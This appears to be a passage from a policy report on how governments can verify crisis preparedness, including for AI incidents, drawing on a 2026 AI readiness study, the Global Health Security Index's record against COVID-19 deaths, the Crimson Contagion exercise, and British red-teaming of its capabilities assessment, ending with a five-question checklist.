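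Regional centres are a reasonable compromise for training. Thailand and Japan set one up in Bangkok that trains officials from across South-East Asia. It is close enough to tailor its teaching to local needs, and Thailand receives help from other countries while helping its neighbours. It probably makes sense for a small country to have its own people who make decisions and know its networks, and to share rare specialists and expensive laboratories with other countries.

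### Keeping harmful skills from spreading

Donors can limit misuse by choosing what to teach. They can start with restoring backups, reading network records and installing updates, because a new response team usually does not need to learn how to break into networks at first. Donors also check the trainees and the agency that will employ them, since a civilian response team is generally a safer recipient than an intelligence service that spies on opposition politicians.

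These checks can fail. From about 2014, former US intelligence staff worked in the United Arab Emirates on a contract that recruiters described as helping the country defend itself. Reuters reported in 2019 that the group had also broken into the phones and computers of journalists, activists and foreign officials. The company that first employed them there had US government permission for its work. In 2021, three of the former staff agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US criminal charges. The initial permission was not enough, and someone also needed to keep checking the team's work.

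Export rules are another control, but they can also hinder defenders. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added tools for breaking into computers to its control list. Security researchers protested that they would need licences to send one another details of a new flaw, and in 2017 the members exempted sharing such details and responding to cyber incidents.

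A shared service can sometimes give countries the benefit of a skill without teaching it to all of them. For example, an AI institute can tell fifty governments that a model helps novices with a dangerous step in making a pathogen, without sharing the prompts it used or the instructions the model gave. The governments then have to trust the institute's findings. To let others challenge those findings without releasing the instructions, the institute could invite a few experts from other countries to inspect the evidence at its offices.

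## Checking whether preparedness is real

A government that relies on a laboratory, whether its own or an ally's, needs to know whether the laboratory would work in an emergency. Ministries usually respond to such questions by listing plans, purchases and training courses. In the airport example, the list would have included the detection radars but not their operators' lapsed contracts. Mengesha and colleagues worked out which capabilities governments need for AI crises, but left for later an audit of how much of each a government has.

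### Documents, exercises and real emergencies

Reading documents is the easiest way to check preparedness. Researchers search laws, budgets and official websites and score every country against the same questions, so they can cover most of the world and repeat the work every few years. But a document shows only that a government has created a post or written a plan, not that anybody fills the post or could carry out the plan.

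An exercise shows whether particular people can do a job together on a particular day. It can reveal faults that would not appear in any document, such as two agencies each expecting the other to make a decision. However, the organisers choose the scenario and can make it as easy as they like.

A real emergency is a more convincing test than an exercise because nobody can adjust it to spare the participants. But it comes too late to help anyone prepare for it, and the outcome may depend heavily on luck. Smaller emergencies provide some evidence earlier. The Cabinet Office reports that in the year to June 2026 the British government dealt with severe storms, a meningitis outbreak in Kent and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship, the MV Hondius. During the January storms it sent two emergency alerts to about 500,000 people, which showed that the alert system works. Bringing more than 20 people home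 from the ship was useful practice, but it is little evidence of whether the country could trace millions of infections. None of the incidents on the Cabinet Office's list began with an AI system.

### A check on readiness for AI

For AI, most of the available evidence comes from documents. The November 2026 study by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found technical evaluation weak in most countries, shows how such a check works. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published it. Zeng Yi works at Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh works at the University of Cambridge. Most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions, and the contributors included Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. China is one of the 24 countries the study assessed. The study gives no country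 an overall score or rank, which limits the room for favouritism and means no government can claim first place.

The researchers broke their 22 indicators into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Each "yes" needed a supporting public document, and general cybersecurity rules counted only if they mentioned AI. Fixed rules then placed the country in one of five tiers for each indicator. The study describes a country in either of the top two tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements".

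| Arrangement | Countries in the top two tiers | What a country had to show, at a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting risk signals | 16 of 24 | An institution that monitors AI risks and an official risk report, plus either regular reports or warnings |
| Responding to incidents | About 40% | An emergency plan that covers AI, some arrangement for coordination, review or recovery, and an exercise or real response since 2024 |
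| Notifying other countries and exercising with them | 7 of 24 | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, plus a sharing agreement or joint notice |
| Reporting incidents | 6 of 24 | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of a specific incident since 2024 |

On this evidence, countries are much better at watching for danger than at dealing with it. Only five had stable arrangements for controlling AI systems in use. To meet that standard, a country had to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted such a system since 2024.

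Part of the difference comes from the rules, though. A government can meet the standard for spotting risks by assigning the job and publishing reports. To meet the standard for reporting incidents, it also needs an incident that officials have dealt with and written up, so a country with an excellent reporting system and no incidents would miss the top tiers. The results therefore show that few governments have a public record of doing the work, but they don't show how many could do it.

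The 13 high-income countries were the best prepared overall, with stronger safety research, testing and specialised bodies. The eight upper-middle-income countries had made progress on institutions and monitoring but were weaker on accountability and international cooperation. The remaining three countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, were about as well prepared overall as the upper-middle-income countries but had more marked weaknesses in technical testing. Because this group is so small, its result on an indicator moves by 33 percentage points when one country changes tier.

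The sample is less varied than 24 countries might suggest, because France, Germany and Italy each received credit for the same European Union laws. The researchers also chose countries partly by how much public information was available, so they probably left out some with the least evidence of preparedness. They warn against applying the results to other countries. A "no" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they searched.

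### Whether an index predicts performance

Nobody can yet compare AI readiness scores with results in a major AI emergency. Researchers have made this comparison for pandemics using the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and its partners first published in 2019. The index uses public information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It also covers their health systems, compliance with international norms and "risk environment", meaning the political and social conditions that make an outbreak harder to control.

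The United States ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index. In February 2020 President Trump showed reporters the ranking as evidence that the country was ready for the new coronavirus. Early studies then found that countries with higher scores reported more COVID-19 infections and deaths, which made the index look useless or even misleading.

Two distortions could produce such a result. Countries with good laboratories and registries record a larger share of their deaths, while in countries with weak testing the true number was often 50 to 100 times the reported number. Richer countries, which tend to score well, also have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people.

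Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both in 183 countries. To deal with poor counting, they used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which are the deaths above the number expected in normal years. To deal with age, they calculated how many people would have died in each country if every age group had died at the American rate:

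*mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected at American rates for each age*

Suppose a country with an old population has 6,000 excess deaths, and American rates would have produced 12,000. Its ratio is 0.5. A country of the same size with a young population has 4,000 excess deaths, but American rates would have produced 2,000, so its ratio is 2. The older country had more excess deaths, but it did better after accounting for age, with a ratio one quarter of the younger country's.

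Before the age adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess death rates was 0.11, on a scale from –1 to 1 where 0 means no relation, which is weak enough to be due to chance. After the adjustment it was –0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess death rates. When the researchers also allowed for national income, a 5-point higher score was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. A 20-point difference would correspond to 0.84, which is large compared with the world average of 1.79.

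The result is fragile, however, because it relies on excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead, the relation disappeared. They point out that those estimates depend more on reported deaths, which brings back some of the counting problem. But the institute's estimates come from a model too. Where nobody counted the deaths, a model has to infer them from other facts about the country, and if those facts resemble the ones in the index, the model itself could produce some of the relation.

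NTI's *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality* says the findings show that investments made before the pandemic saved lives, which is a stronger claim than a comparison between countries can support. NTI also had an interest in the outcome, since it helped create the index and its researchers helped lead the study. The study does, however, report the estimates that gave no result.

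Even the favourable correlation, –0.39, accounts for only about 15 per cent of the differences between countries. The United States had the highest score in the 2021 edition too, but it ranked 41st of 57 high-income countries on its mortality ratio. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this ranking to differing state policies, early rules that slowed the spread of testing, and mixed messages to the public.

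The mortality ratio was most strongly linked to the general quality of government. Its correlation with government effectiveness was –0.60, compared with –0.14 for laboratory systems and –0.12 for exercising response plans, and the last two could both be chance. Laboratories and exercises could still be useful, since a country's paperwork may show that an exercise took place but not whether anybody learned from it.

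The GHS Index team has examined whether its 2019 edition collected the right information. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, published in 2026, used the 2021 edition and tracked excess deaths until 2024. It suggests that such indexes may indicate a country's general capacity better than they predict deaths among countries with similar economies. An index is therefore most useful for finding gaps to ask about and is a poor basis for telling citizens that their country is ready.

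### Crimson Contagion

In 2019 the United States also had better evidence about its readiness than a ranking. From 13 to 16 August, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a new strain of bird flu. In the scenario, tourists fell ill in China and carried the virus home, and doctors detected the first US case in Chicago. Participants started 47 days after that case, when 110 million people in the United States were forecast to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

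Officials from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 74 local health departments and regional coalitions took part in the exercise, along with 87 hospitals. More than 35 real operations centres opened for it. Evaluators at each site recorded what the players did and compared it with the existing plans.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes serious faults in pandemic preparedness. Federal plans put HHS in charge of the response, but no law or directive let it assign tasks to other departments. HHS also had too little money, and would have needed more than $10 billion at once for vaccines and equipment. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or drugs, and other countries would be competing for the same supplies. States did not know how to ask the federal government for help. HHS and FEMA, the federal disaster agency,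 used different information systems and sent separate briefings to the White House.

Some parts of the exercise worked. Senior officials could hold their meetings remotely, and staff from HHS and FEMA learned a good deal about each other's operations. Government Technology reports that dozens of people from Connecticut's health department took part, and that many of them were leading the state's response to COVID-19 less than a year later.

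Robert Kadlec, the official in charge, signed the summary of findings on 9 December 2019. According to HuffPost, which cites *The New York Times*, the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. Several of the faults then recurred. Congress approved its first emergency funding, $8.3 billion, on 5 March 2020, more than six weeks after the first confirmed American case. Later that month the White House transferred leadership of the response from HHS to FEMA.

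Part of this is excusable, since nobody could have built mask factories or passed a new law between August and January. But the exercise was far from the first warning. GAO's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) counted 74 exercises on biological emergencies involving several federal agencies between 2009 and 2019, almost seven a year. The auditors examined 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks, which contained more than 500 findings. The agencies had no routine for studying such results together to find patterns and underlying causes.

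Without that step, each agency tends to fix the problems it controls. If five exercises show that hospitals do not know whom to ask for masks, officials may correct five telephone lists. But if the real cause is that nobody has the authority to share out the masks, the sixth exercise will produce the same finding.

### Designing an exercise that can be failed

Crimson Contagion exposed many faults, but it set no standard that the players had to meet. Its objectives were mostly to "examine" arrangements and "further understand" roles. It also skipped the first 47 days of its simulated pandemic. In the real pandemic, the United States lost much of that period because the first federal test kits were faulty. Government Technology reports that the scenario included a shortage of testing, but the exercise started too late to show how the shortage would arise or whether officials could prevent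 it.

In the airport example, the organisers first write down what counts as success, such as the control tower closing the runway within ten minutes of the first drone sighting. They choose an hour with no flights, on a night that only they and a safety supervisor know about, and use whoever is on shift. Someone from outside the airport times the response. The staff have to call the real telephone numbers, and the organisers make one important person unreachable, because in an emergency somebody usually is.

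The airport fails the test if the runway is still open after ten minutes. The organisers then find out why, assign each fault to an official with a deadline for correcting it, and repeat the test. After the airport passes, they change the scenario so that staff do not simply learn the test.

Passing one test proves little, because a response that works only half the time will pass one test in two, and three in a row one time in eight. Even a response that works nine times in ten has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 29 tests in a row, so the airport would need about 29 straight passes to show convincingly that its response is more reliable than that. No country can hold 29 national exercises, but an airport can easily make a night-time call every fortnight. Frequent small tests are therefore a good way to measure whether people answer and know their jobs, but large exercises are needed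 to find out whether many organisations can work together.

Managers may object that a public failure will embarrass staff and frighten passengers. If failure ends people's careers, they will hide faults or ask for easier tests. A sensible rule is to tolerate failure in an exercise but not a fault that is still uncorrected a year later.

Britain can apply this in 2027. Defence Online (2026) reports that Operation Albiston Shadow, the country's largest home defence exercise in decades, will involve ministers and hundreds of officials over several days. It will test the response to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking without open war. The government is also rewriting its secret crisis plans, the "War Books", last updated in 2004. Officials know the exercise is coming, so it will test the plans better if some events are unannounced.

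### Red-teaming the British assessment

A government can also use a red team to test its claims in the office before testing them in the field. A red team is a group whose job is to find out how a plan or judgement could be wrong. In 2026 the British government used one for the first time on the National Capabilities Assessment, its internal review of emergency response. The Cabinet Office set up the team with support from the Government Office for Science, and its sessions covered every capability in the review.

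Departments have a reason to judge their own work generously, and they may no longer notice their assumptions. Suppose a department reports that it can decontaminate 500 people an hour after a chemical attack. A red team might ask how many of the trained staff work at weekends, and whether another department is counting on the same staff. If two departments are both counting on the same 40 people, each plan may look sound until an emergency requires both plans at once.

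This improves on self-assessment, but the team still works for the government it is judging, and questioning a claim does not show that the capability works. The Cabinet Office also plans panels of experts from outside government to examine preparedness for the most serious crises. It ran a pilot in December 2025 but had not launched the full programme by July 2026. Officials have also been assessing local emergency capabilities, including those for evacuation and flooding, and have used the results to find gaps between local and national plans.

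The initial findings of Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, went into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, and the government aims to complete a full report in the winter. After Exercise Cygnus in 2016, officials recorded lessons but did not finish acting on most of them, so Pegasus will have to be judged by whether the government fixes the problems the exercise found.

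The public cannot follow those repairs if the findings stay secret. Publishing every weakness would help an attacker, but the government could publish how many serious weaknesses it found, how many it has repaired and when it last tested the repairs. A parliamentary committee could check the details in private.

### A checklist

Anyone can check a claim of preparedness by asking five questions, without seeing classified plans. An official who runs a working capability should be able to answer them quickly. Good answers do not prove that the government has chosen the right capability, which should be judged using scenarios.

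1. Who is the named owner? It should be one official with the power to make others act. HHS was in charge of the American response on paper but could not give other departments tasks.
2. How many trained staff are in post today, and how many would answer at two in the morning? Funded posts do not count while they are empty.
3. Where will the money come from after the current budget cycle? Radars that should last ten years need operators and repairs for ten years.
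4. When did somebody last test the capability, and what result would have counted as a failure? A test from before the present staff arrived says little about them.
5. Which faults has the owner corrected since then, and who has checked the corrections? The best answer is the date of a second test that the capability passed after failing the first.
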